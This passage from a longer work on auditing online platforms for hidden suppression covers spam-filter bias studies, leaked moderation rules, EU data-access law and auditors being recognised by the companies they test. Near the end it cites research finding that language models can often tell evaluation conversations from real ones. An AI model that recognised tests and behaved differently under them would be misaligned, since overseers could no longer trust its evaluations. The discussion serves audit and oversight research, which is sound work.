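An accusation of suppression can contain three separate claims. The first is an *unequal effect*, meaning that one group fares worse than another. The second is that the system applies a *rule that uses the suspected trait*, such as a sender's party or a link's destination. The third is *intent*, meaning that someone at the company wanted the result.

The dispute over Gmail's spam filter shows why an unequal effect does not by itself establish targeting. For the 2020 US elections, Iqbal and colleagues created 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates. They left 22 of the accounts on each service untouched. In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam and 8.2% of those from left-wing candidates. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of emails from the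 left than from the right. This is good evidence of an unequal effect, at least for new accounts that did nothing with their mail.

To show that Gmail's filter used the sender's party, the researchers would have needed both sides to send identical emails. They could not arrange that, so they used *propensity score matching*. They estimated how likely each email was to come from the right, using features such as length, capital letters and the number of links, and then paired emails from opposite sides with nearly equal estimates. They did the same using the words associated with various topics. The gap on Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points in every set of matched emails.

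Iqbal and colleagues concluded that party affiliation appeared to play some role. Their matching rules out the simplest alternatives, but it never matched emails on form and topic together, and it could not account for how often other users had reported each sender. The researchers suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. This is plausible because in the Gmail accounts where they repeatedly moved every email from spam to the inbox, the share of right-wing emails marked as spam fell to about 5%.

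*Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, offers the simpler explanation that Republican emails may have looked more like spam. On its own, this does not explain why Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way, unless their filters judged spam by different features.

Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to believe that any of the companies had acted deliberately, but their data could not have established intent either way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists developers' intentions among the things a black-box audit cannot reveal. Investigators usually need messages, instructions or testimony from inside the company to establish intent.

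The courts did not settle whether the filter was biased either. TechRadar's headline, *Gmail does not discriminate against Republicans, judge rules*, is misleading. The article reports that in 2023 the judge dismissed what he called a "close case" because the committee had not adequately alleged bad faith. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on other grounds, including that the committee was not a Gmail user.

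Outsiders established beyond reasonable doubt that X's delays affected links unequally, and came close to establishing that a rule based on destination was responsible. The delay affected rivals and continued after the first repairs, so intent is the most likely explanation, but no outsider saw an instruction to impose it.

### Whether an unequal effect is enough

Some people argue that auditors should focus on effects, since an author who loses half her audience is no better off if the cause was an accident. Effects are also what outsiders can measure, so requiring proof of a rule can protect companies simply because they keep their systems secret. A company can also choose a neutral-sounding rule because of whom it will hurt, as American Airlines did with its flight listings.

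A strict test for a rule changes one marker, such as the name on a résumé, and keeps everything else the same. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) discuss how race and gender affect much of a person's life, including many of the things that such a test holds fixed. A platform could pass the test by treating two posts identically when only the author's name differs, yet still penalise a dialect that mostly one group speaks.

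The case for demanding proof of a targeting rule is that almost any useful rule affects groups unequally. X's Community Notes lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 19,569 such notes and found 2.3 times as many on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of tweets, so posting volume does not explain the gap. If X lowered the ranking of every post with a helpful note, Republicans would lose more reach, even though the rule mentions no party. To equalise the effect, X would have to treat equally misleading posts differently depending on who wrote them.

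Both arguments are reasonable, and the right standard of evidence depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial, in which the starting hypothesis is like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. An auditor who wants a company to explain itself can reasonably rely on a large, well-measured effect. An auditor who accuses the company of targeting someone should also have evidence that neither a fault nor a general rule caused the effect, because a false accusation does more harm than an unnecessary question.

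Vecchione and colleagues also describe audits in which auditors look for the factors behind an unequal outcome and then consider whether each is a legitimate basis for the decision. If Mara's platform halves the reach of every post with an outside link, the tenants' groups have not shown that it targets them. They can still argue that a rule meant to keep people on the site should not apply to petitions.

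## Checking outside findings against company disclosures

Outsiders rarely learn whether their conclusions about suppression were right. In a few disputes, leaked documents, court cases or the companies' own publications later provided inside information. In those disputes, users and researchers were mostly right that a platform had restricted something, but less often right about why. These cases can't be used to calculate a general success rate, because disputes that end in a leak or a lawsuit are not typical.

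### TikTok's leaked moderation rules

In September 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Washington Post reporters searched TikTok for the city's name and found selfies, food and singalongs but hardly any sign of the protests. TikTok said this was because people came to the app for entertainment. About ten days later, the Guardian published leaked guidelines that required TikTok's moderators to restrict videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Moderators deleted some kinds of video and marked others "visible to self", which left them online but limited their distribution.

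The leak confirmed the suspicion that TikTok had restricted topics the Chinese government dislikes, but those rules may not have caused what the reporters saw. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, said it had retired the guidelines in May, before the largest protests. The rules may still have affected later research. The Network Contagion Research Institute's 2023 comparison counted every post since TikTok's launch, so a rule that TikTok dropped in 2019 could have lowered the totals for Tibet.

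Some of the rules were worded generally. One covered the distortion of any country's history and listed Tiananmen Square alongside the Cambodian genocide. Auditors who posted videos about both events might have found the videos hidden and concluded that TikTok had a neutral rule about atrocities.

In December 2019, the German site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had also told moderators to limit the reach of people they considered vulnerable to bullying, such as users with autism, Down's syndrome or facial disfigurements. TikTok showed some of their videos only in the country of upload, and stopped recommending others once they had 6,000 to 10,000 views. The company acknowledged the policy and called it a temporary measure against bullying. Such a cap affects public view counts, but researchers who compare typical videos would miss it, because most videos never reach 6,000 views. They would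 have to compare how many videos by the targeted users and by other users went far beyond 10,000 views.

In March 2020, The Intercept published further documents with instructions for moderators to keep videos out of the For You feed if the people in them looked "ugly" or the surroundings looked poor. TikTok replied that most of the rules were no longer in use and that some appeared never to have been used. A leaked rule is strong evidence that someone at the company wrote it down, but weaker evidence of how often or where moderators applied it.

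### The labels in the Twitter Files

Prominent conservatives had been accusing Twitter of shadowbanning them since at least 2018. In December 2022, soon after buying the company, Elon Musk gave internal records to several journalists, who published their findings as the "Twitter Files". One of them, Bari Weiss, posted screenshots from Twitter's moderation software that showed labels on individual accounts. The talk-show host Dan Bongino had "Search Blacklist", the activist Charlie Kirk had "Do Not Amplify", and Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed Covid lockdowns, had "Trends Blacklist".

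The screenshots confirmed that Twitter had put labels on particular accounts that reduced their visibility, without telling the owners. The company's denials had relied on a definition of shadow banning that excluded such labels. But the screenshots did not establish that Twitter treated conservatives worse than others. The journalists chose which accounts to publish and did not report how many accounts on each side carried the labels. The published screenshots could have looked the same even if equally many prominent left-wing accounts had been labeled.

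The labels also reveal gaps in the outside tests. Shadowban.eu's search test could in principle have detected a search blacklist, but none of its four tests covered trends. After visiting Twitter's headquarters, Bhattacharya wrote that the company had put him on the trends blacklist the day he joined, in August 2021. If so, he could not have detected it by looking for a drop in views, because he had no earlier period of normal reach to compare with.

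### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter could test far better than any outsider whether its ranking favoured one political side. When it introduced a ranked home feed in 2016, it randomly selected a small share of accounts to keep a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2021) used this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* gives the full sample as 46.5 million accounts with the ranked feed and 11.6 million without it.

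For a set of tweets T, such as all tweets by one party's legislators, the researchers calculated

a(T) = [(share of ranked-feed accounts that saw any of T) / (share of chronological-feed accounts that saw any of T) − 1] × 100%.

In Canada, the ranking amplified Liberal tweets by 43% and Conservative tweets by 167%. If 10% of accounts with chronological timelines saw at least one tweet from each party, about 14% of accounts with ranked timelines would see one from the Liberals and 27% would see one from the Conservatives. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. According to Scimex's *Twitter algorithms amplify right-wing politics*, the study found no evidence that the ranking amplified the far left or far right more than mainstream politicians.

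Outsiders could not have run this experiment because they cannot randomly assign millions of established accounts to different feeds for years, or record every tweet those accounts see. They can, however, compare two feeds for the same volunteer, as Milli and colleagues did.

The finding contradicts the claim that Twitter's ranking held conservative politicians back as a group in 2020. It also agrees in direction with the later outside audits by Duskin and colleagues and by Efstratiou and colleagues. This agreement is encouraging for the method of comparing two feeds, but it doesn't directly test the audits' accuracy because they covered different users and dates.

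A party's overall amplification is weak evidence about any one politician's. When Huszár and colleagues compared legislators individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Parties can still differ as groups because the party figure counts each viewer once. Two legislators who each reach 10% of users reach 20% together if their audiences are separate, but only 10% if their audiences are the same.

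The experiment would also miss restrictions outside the home feed. Twitter could have kept Bongino out of search while its ranking increased the reach of Republican legislators. The algorithm also had some influence on the control group, because people with ranked feeds retweeted posts into the chronological ones. Twitter's own staff led the study, but that is less reason for suspicion because they published a skew they could not explain instead of clearing the company.

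### A restricted user takes X to court

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar, posted on X about his newspaper article criticising a proposed EU law against child abuse, which he thought would enable mass surveillance. Soon afterwards, according to Leiden University (2025), he learned that his account was restricted when other users told him they could not find him.

X first sent him a general reply saying that its automated systems might have triggered temporary restrictions. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in January 2024, X told him it had restricted his account because it had wrongly associated a post with child sexual exploitation. X had lifted the restriction by then.

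People who could not find Mekić in X's search were right that something had hidden him. X attributed this to a moderation error, though someone who knew only that a critic of a surveillance law had vanished from search might reasonably have suspected targeting. The subject of his post probably did matter, since a filter looking for child exploitation is more likely to flag an article about child abuse than other articles. To distinguish this from a penalty for criticism, Mekić would have needed a control post that praised the law in similar words. X's account is plausible, but X gave it only after he had taken the company to court, and no independent expert had checked it against the records.

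On 5 July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on his claim under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) writes that, to his knowledge, the ruling was the first on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first to award damages under the DSA.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a user "clear and specific" reasons when it removes or demotes their content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The company must state:

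- what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it will last
- the facts behind it, and whether automated software detected the content or made the decision
- the law or the term that the content allegedly broke
- how the user can challenge the decision

The company must send these reasons by the time the restriction begins. Techdirt objects that this forces platforms to explain themselves to trolls, and that it effectively outlaws shadowbans against malicious users, because shadowbans work only if the user does not notice them. The law exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a company need not alert ordinary spammers. The objection still has some force, because there is no similar exemption for someone who harasses people by hand.

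The absence of a notice doesn't prove that nothing happened. A company can break the law, as X did, and Article 17 covers penalties for illegal content and broken terms, not ordinary ranking. If Mara's platform lowered every post with an outside link to keep people on the site, without claiming that links broke its terms, it would probably owe her no explanation under this article.

The day before, the same court had ruled on Mekić's separate claim under data protection law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that X had to explain the automated decision and give information about its reputation scores, its labels and Guano, an internal system that tracks moderation actions on an account. Researchers would need this information to judge a visibility test. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it failed to comply. It supplied some information in August 2024, but the two sides were back in court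 in March 2025, so even a user who wins may wait years for a full answer.

### What X's published code can confirm

X has also published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. Outsiders can use it to find out which restrictions the system can apply, but it is easy to misread. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a label for crisis misinformation in the 2023 code seemed to concern only Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. Some people had thought it showed that Twitter was demoting posts.

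The same code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* explains why this doesn't mean two to four times the reach. A higher score might move one post from 900th place to 400th, where still nobody sees it, and another from 12th place to first.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the software and data behind it. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something X had not published. For example, all 30 weights for the predicted types of engagement defaulted to zero, and the real values were missing. The code contained a DoNotAmplify label, much like the one on Kirk's account, but nothing about what triggers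 it.

Code can also be out of date. The 2025 release still included parts of older feeds that no longer ran, with 36 references to settings the release did not define. An auditor who did not check which parts were active could have accused X of using a mechanism it had abandoned.

A label's name is also weak evidence of what the label means. X's language model, Grok, can mark posts as spam or low quality, but the code does not define either term. Bekavac and Mayer point to a similar problem at Meta, whose AI agent, Muse, describes some blocked websites as being on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

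X released another version of its algorithm in January 2026. The new system uses a model similar to Grok to predict what each user will like or share. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that this code was "redacted" and could not support an audit (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

X disclosed more in its August 2026 release. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the codebase grew roughly 10 to 15 times larger and now included the weights for different signals. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems. If the weights are complete, they fill one of the most important gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2025 version. X still withholds some information to make manipulation harder.

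Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it has published. In July, Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Such a review would make the code much better evidence if the reviewers could also see the settings X uses in practice.

### What "Under the Hood" tells a user

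The August release came with a restriction report, which users can download from a settings page called "Under the Hood". According to Social Media Today, X first offered the report to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the past month.

The download is a JSON file, a text format meant mainly for software. It covers labels that X applied to the account or its posts over the past calendar month. According to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), the file gives totals but does not list which posts had which label. One user learned that two of his posts carried labels for adult content, which hid them from minors and from people who did not follow him. If Mara posted 60 times in a month and her file showed two labelled posts, she would have to guess which two.

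Begeek also describes the labels in the new code, which cover spam, violence, impersonation, hateful content and several kinds of adult content. A "civic integrity" label can limit a post to its author's own profile after another user reports it. X says it reserves that label for critical cases. None of the labels is openly political, but neither was "Search Blacklist", and a label's name alone does not show whom X applies it to.

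In September, X expanded the tool to show restrictions that governments had demanded under local law. The tool is more specific about these restrictions. Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) reports that it names the country and the posts concerned, so users can tell legal demands from X's own decisions.

A visibility test can show that some company files are false, but it can't prove that a file is complete. If the file on an account shows no label, but strangers repeatedly fail to find the account when they should be able to, then either the file is incomplete or something other than a label is hiding the account. If the file shows no label and strangers find everything, the ranking model may still be giving the posts low scores.

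Auditors can partly work around the file's lack of detail by choosing what an account posts. Suppose several volunteers with eligible accounts spend a month posting only about the tenants' petition, and others post only about a bake sale. If a petition account made ten posts and its file shows a total of ten labelled posts, the auditors know that X labelled every one, even though the file does not list them.

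### Instagram's Account Status

Instagram's Account Status shows creators whether their profile or posts break its recommendation guidelines, which would keep them off the Explore page and out of the feeds of people who don't follow them. The researcher Carolina Are asked 100 pole-dancing creators about it. They had good reason to be interested, because Instagram apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding posts under their most-used hashtags. As with Mekić, outsiders had correctly noticed a restriction that the company said was a mistake.

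According to LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026), 65% of respondents said that notifications about violations had not improved their experience, and 72% said the same about being able to appeal. Carolina Are calls the tool "performative". Respondents complained that Instagram told them a post could not be recommended without explaining why or how to fix it. Some saw Instagram flag a post again after an appeal, or never learned the outcome.

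The survey is good evidence of how the tool fails people who depend on it. It covers one group whose posts often come close to Instagram's limits on nudity, so the percentages may not apply to other groups. It also did not measure whether the statuses were accurate. An auditor checking a test can use a "not eligible" status without the reasons and working appeal that a creator needs, as long as the status is accurate. Because repeated flagging may change a post's status within days, auditors would have to record the status and run the test on the same day.

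### Which disclosures can calibrate a test

Researchers calibrate a visibility test by comparing its results with a record they trust, called the *ground truth*. The record has to identify the account or post and include cases without a restriction. Without those cases, researchers can measure how many restrictions the test catches but not how often it raises a false alarm.

| Disclosure | Identifies accounts or posts | Includes unrestricted cases |
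|---|---|---|
| TikTok's leaked rules | No | No |
| Twitter Files screenshots | Accounts | No |
| Twitter's experiment | Only groups | Yes |
| Records from Mekić's case | Both | No |
| Article 17 notices | Both | No |
| Under the Hood | Accounts, with totals for posts | Yes |
| Account Status | Both | Yes |

Leaked rules, screenshots and published code are most useful before testing, when researchers decide which restrictions to look for. Researchers could have used Twitter's experiment to calibrate outside measurements of political amplification, but only if someone had taken those measurements in 2020. With Article 17 notices from volunteers in the EU, they could estimate what share of acknowledged demotions a test detects.

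Under the Hood is the best candidate for measuring both kinds of error on X, because it covers people whether or not they suspect suppression. Suppose 1,000 volunteers agree to share their files, and strangers who haven't seen the files search for each account every day for a month. 25 of the files show a label that should hide the account from search. The strangers could not find 20 of those 25 accounts, or 10 of the other 975. The search test would catch 80% of labelled accounts and flag about 1% of the rest. Researchers could use rates measured this way, instead of invented ones, in a calculation like the one for Mara.

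The 80% would still be uncertain because only 25 accounts had the label, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 93%. The daily searches also matter because restrictions can expire within days, so a single search that month would make a good test look bad.

This calibration assumes that X's files are accurate. The ten unlabelled accounts that strangers could not find might be false alarms, or X might have restricted them without the files showing it. Researchers could search for those accounts again from other devices and ask X about any that stayed hidden. They could not calibrate a test for lower ranking this way, because a file of labels does not include the ranking model's scores for posts.

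## Blocked access, legal rights and companies that recognise auditors

The calibration just described would require strangers to search for 1,000 accounts every day for a month, or about 30,000 searches in total. Researchers would want to automate this, but X's terms of service forbid crawling or scraping without its written consent. Meta lets approved researchers query Instagram through an official interface, but only 1,000 times a week, so the same study would take 30 weeks there if each search took one query. Unless a law overrides these limits, the company being audited decides how much data auditors can collect, and it may also be able to identify their requests.

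### What the official interfaces leave out

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how much of what users see is available to researchers. They ran test accounts on Instagram's Explore page before the 2024 US election and on TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election, and saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. They then requested the same posts, more than 4,000 in all, through the companies' research APIs and retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

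The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which alone excluded 49% of the posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.5%.

Other gaps matter more to someone looking for suppression. The APIs omit Stories and live streams, so researchers could not use them to check a claim like Meta's that a bug had reduced the reach of Stories. The APIs also exclude deleted posts, and both companies require researchers to erase their own copies. At the last check, 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Users may have deleted many of the missing posts themselves, but the APIs don't show why a post is missing.

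The APIs also omit most of the data attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields and the API returned 100. The names of some missing fields suggest that they record downranking or limits on sharing. Meta does not document these fields, so their meaning is uncertain, and researchers who rely on the API never see them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X's API does not show which posts carry "restricted engagement" limits, although this information is public on the site.

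Some interfaces also let the company watch the research. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), researchers outside universities must do their analysis in a computing environment where TikTok can monitor everything they do. TikTok employees check larger queries before releasing the results.

Collecting data independently avoids these limits, but changes to a platform's code can disrupt it. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that a change to Facebook's code temporarily hampered Citizen Browser, The Markup's project for recording what consenting users saw.

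### Two disputes with Facebook in 2021

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University helped create Ad Observer, a browser extension that let Facebook users share the political advertisements they were shown. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that they stop using it by 30 November, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook Effort to Squelch Research on Disinformation*. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their project, the Ad Observatory.

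Facebook defended its decision on privacy grounds. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021), a director at the company, wrote that the extension collected usernames and links to profiles, including those of people who had neither installed it nor consented. He added that the researchers had turned down a more comprehensive data set on election advertising. He also linked the decision to Facebook's privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

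The FTC rejected that link within days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Facebook's chief executive that the order did not bar exceptions "for good-faith research in the public interest". By then, Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require it to act. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* points out that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

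Facebook's general concern was still reasonable, since an extension that can read a user's feed could also copy friends' private posts. Independent reviewers can check whether an extension does this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that it reviewed Ad Observer twice, including its code and how it asked for consent, and rejected Facebook's claims.

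The account closures did not stop the extension. Edelson told The Markup that it would "continue on unimpeded" because it ran in volunteers' browsers. But the public website and a tool for civil society groups had to close because they relied on data from Facebook's advertising library.

AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project the same summer, after about 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension. AlgorithmWatch writes that Facebook asked for a meeting in May 2021, cited a ban on automated collection in its terms, and spoke of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. Facebook also complained about privacy, and the group replied that its server immediately deleted data about people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue. The group decided it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth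 a trillion dollars, so no court examined either side's argument.

### Scraping and test accounts in US courts

US courts have made such research less likely to count as a crime, but companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract. The main criminal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged it because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination using invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a site's terms of service in this way was not a crime under the Act.

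LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn's public profiles, shows that scrapers still risk claims for breach of contract. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Act. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ then agreed to a judgment of $500,000 against it.

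In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge interpreted Meta's terms as not covering people who scrape public pages while logged out. On this reasoning, researchers who collect public view counts without logging in take less legal risk than those who run sock puppet accounts, because anyone who opens an account accepts the terms.

Another judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for a report criticising X, and found that X had sued to punish the group for its speech. These rulings come from courts below the Supreme Court, and some address only preliminary questions, so other courts may decide differently.

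### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union gives some researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers the services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, and it provides two routes:

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Already public on the platform | Not public |
| Who approves the request | The platform | A national regulator |
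| Fully in effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both paragraph 4 and paragraph 12, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights. Paragraph 12 could help auditors count views or find missing posts. Ranking scores and account labels are not public, so auditors would have to request them under paragraph 4.

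In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. A third of the fine was for breaches of Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees assessing them. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so he is not a neutral observer, but the figures come from the Commission's decision.

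X argued that the rules were unclear and that hostile governments could pose as researchers to gather information about its users. It also said that letting researchers scrape would open the site to everyone. The European Commission answered that X could exempt eligible researchers and still block everybody else. Marsh and Seiling note that anyone could buy equivalent access from X for $5,000 a month, which also weakened its security argument.

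The Commission's reasoning on scraping supports the methods described in earlier sections. It held that an official API cannot replace independent collection, because researchers need to probe a recommender system and observe how it responds. X therefore cannot require eligible researchers to ask permission before scraping public data. The ruling concerns public data, so it does not by itself settle whether X must allow fictitious accounts.

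X is challenging the decision in court. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three actions filed on 16 February 2026, one by Musk himself. The notice for one action, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), includes the claim that the Commission read paragraph 12 too broadly. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, then pending before the EU's General Court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

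In July 2026, the European Commission accepted a plan under which X will process applications faster, give free access, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri, in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026), observe that X has promised only to remove the scraping ban from its terms, so it might still block researchers by technical means. They want the audit to compare what X's API returns with what users see.

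Researchers can sue for access without waiting for the Commission. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, API access without quotas for a study of the Hungarian elections. The court held that researchers can enforce paragraph 12 themselves and can sue where they are based. The group and its legal team describe the case in Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. The ruling does not bind other German courts, but they often follow such decisions.

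Paragraph 4 has had less effect so far. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

### Permission to test AI models

Article 40 helps researchers study a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service, so they usually depend on the provider's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, prohibited users from extracting outputs automatically or bypassing protective measures. Developers who pay for an API can automate their requests, but the answers they get may differ from those in the consumer app.

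Auditing can also look like misuse, because auditors may have to ask about a drug or a protest hundreds of times to learn whether a model withholds information about it. If the provider closes their account, they lose access to the model and may be unable to finish the study.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend those people's accounts for the testing. Protecting only those who follow the rules limits the risk of malicious users posing as researchers, and Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

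In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues called for standard reports of the flaws testers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report to every company whose model may share the flaw.

These proposals suit a tester who has found a dangerous answer and wants the company to fix it. Registering with the company in advance is a problem for an auditor looking for hidden suppression, because it reveals who is testing and perhaps which subjects they are testing. An independent body could hold the auditors' names until they finish, which would give them legal protection without identifying them to the company.

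### When a company recognises the auditor

Uber used a program called Greyball to identify city officials investigating its service, as Isaac reported in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017). In Portland in 2014, an inspector opened the app to order a car and saw vehicles that did not exist. He could not tell from his screen what other customers saw.

The same weakness can affect any black-box audit. Suppose a platform hides 30% of posts about rent, but recognises 90% of the auditors' posts and doesn't hide those. The auditors will find that about 3% of their posts are hidden. If they publish 10,000 test posts instead of 100, their margin of error shrinks from about three percentage points to a third of a point, but their estimate stays near 3%.

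A clean result may be weak evidence against suppression if the platform can recognise auditors. Suppose auditors think there is a 50% chance that a platform suppresses a topic, and their test catches real suppression 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the platform cannot recognise them and they find nothing, the probability of suppression falls to about 17% by Bayes' theorem. If a suppressing platform always recognises them and treats them normally, it will pass the test 95% of the time, the same rate as a platform that does not suppress the topic, so a clean result leaves the probability at 50%.

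A company that recognises auditors has a reason to treat them well, so being recognised casts less doubt on a finding of suppression than on a finding of no suppression. The main exception is when a platform mistakes test accounts for bots and restricts them.

In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) prove that a remote service can give a false explanation that fits any single decision, because it can always construct an acceptable rule that leads to the same result. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their origin but blames their shoes. The guest sees only one decision, so they can't tell that the explanation is false. Likewise, if Mara's platform tells her that it demoted a video because of spam, she can't disprove this from the notice alone.

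Users might detect a false explanation by comparing the ones they receive. If a bouncer says he turned a guest away because of his shoes, but admits another guest in the same shoes, his explanation was false. However, Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to spot such contradictions in practice, because the two cases have to match on everything the explanation mentions.

Choosing better questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that may change its model after an audit as long as the answers to the audit questions stay the same. A simple model can't change much under that condition because each answer constrains many others, but a model flexible enough to fit any data can change every answer the audit didn't check. For such models, the researchers prove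 that no strategy for choosing questions estimates a property such as equal treatment of two groups better than random sampling does.

An AI model may also recognise a test without its provider's help. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%. This is evidence that the model could tell the difference when asked, but it doesn't show that the model changed its answers as a result.

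### Designs that are harder to defeat

When a company can recognise auditors, the most direct remedy is to measure ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions, and researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Volunteers' logs provide similar evidence about platforms because they record how a platform treats people who use it for their own purposes.

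A company could still identify volunteers once a study begins and treat them better. Records of what they saw before they joined are safer, because later special treatment cannot affect what they had already seen. Data exports can supply these records if the company compiles them fully. People who use AI models may also have saved old conversations themselves.

Auditors can also compare sources that a company would have to manipulate separately. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) analyses this approach. If a company falsifies only its official API's answers, they won't match scraped pages. The comparison works only if auditors know how closely the two sources should agree. As Bekavac and Mayer's study illustrates, an API can omit half of what users see because of a follower threshold, even if no one has falsified an answer.

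Suppose test accounts that follow Mara see 40% of her posts about the petition and 40% of her posts about a bake sale. Volunteers who follow her also see 40% of the bake-sale posts, but only 20% of the petition posts. The platform may be exempting the test accounts from a restriction, or it may have learned that her real followers skip petitions. Auditors could distinguish between these explanations by looking at volunteers who regularly click on petitions. If those volunteers also see only 20% of the petition posts, the test accounts' results are weak evidence that the platform isn't suppressing them.

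Agreement between the two sources would be better evidence than either alone that the platform is not suppressing the topic, provided the company could not recognise both groups. Auditors who cannot rule this out should claim a clean result only for the accounts they tested. The Commission, as a regulator, can go further because it can demand information from a platform and penalise it for false or incomplete answers.

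## Detecting a silently changed AI model

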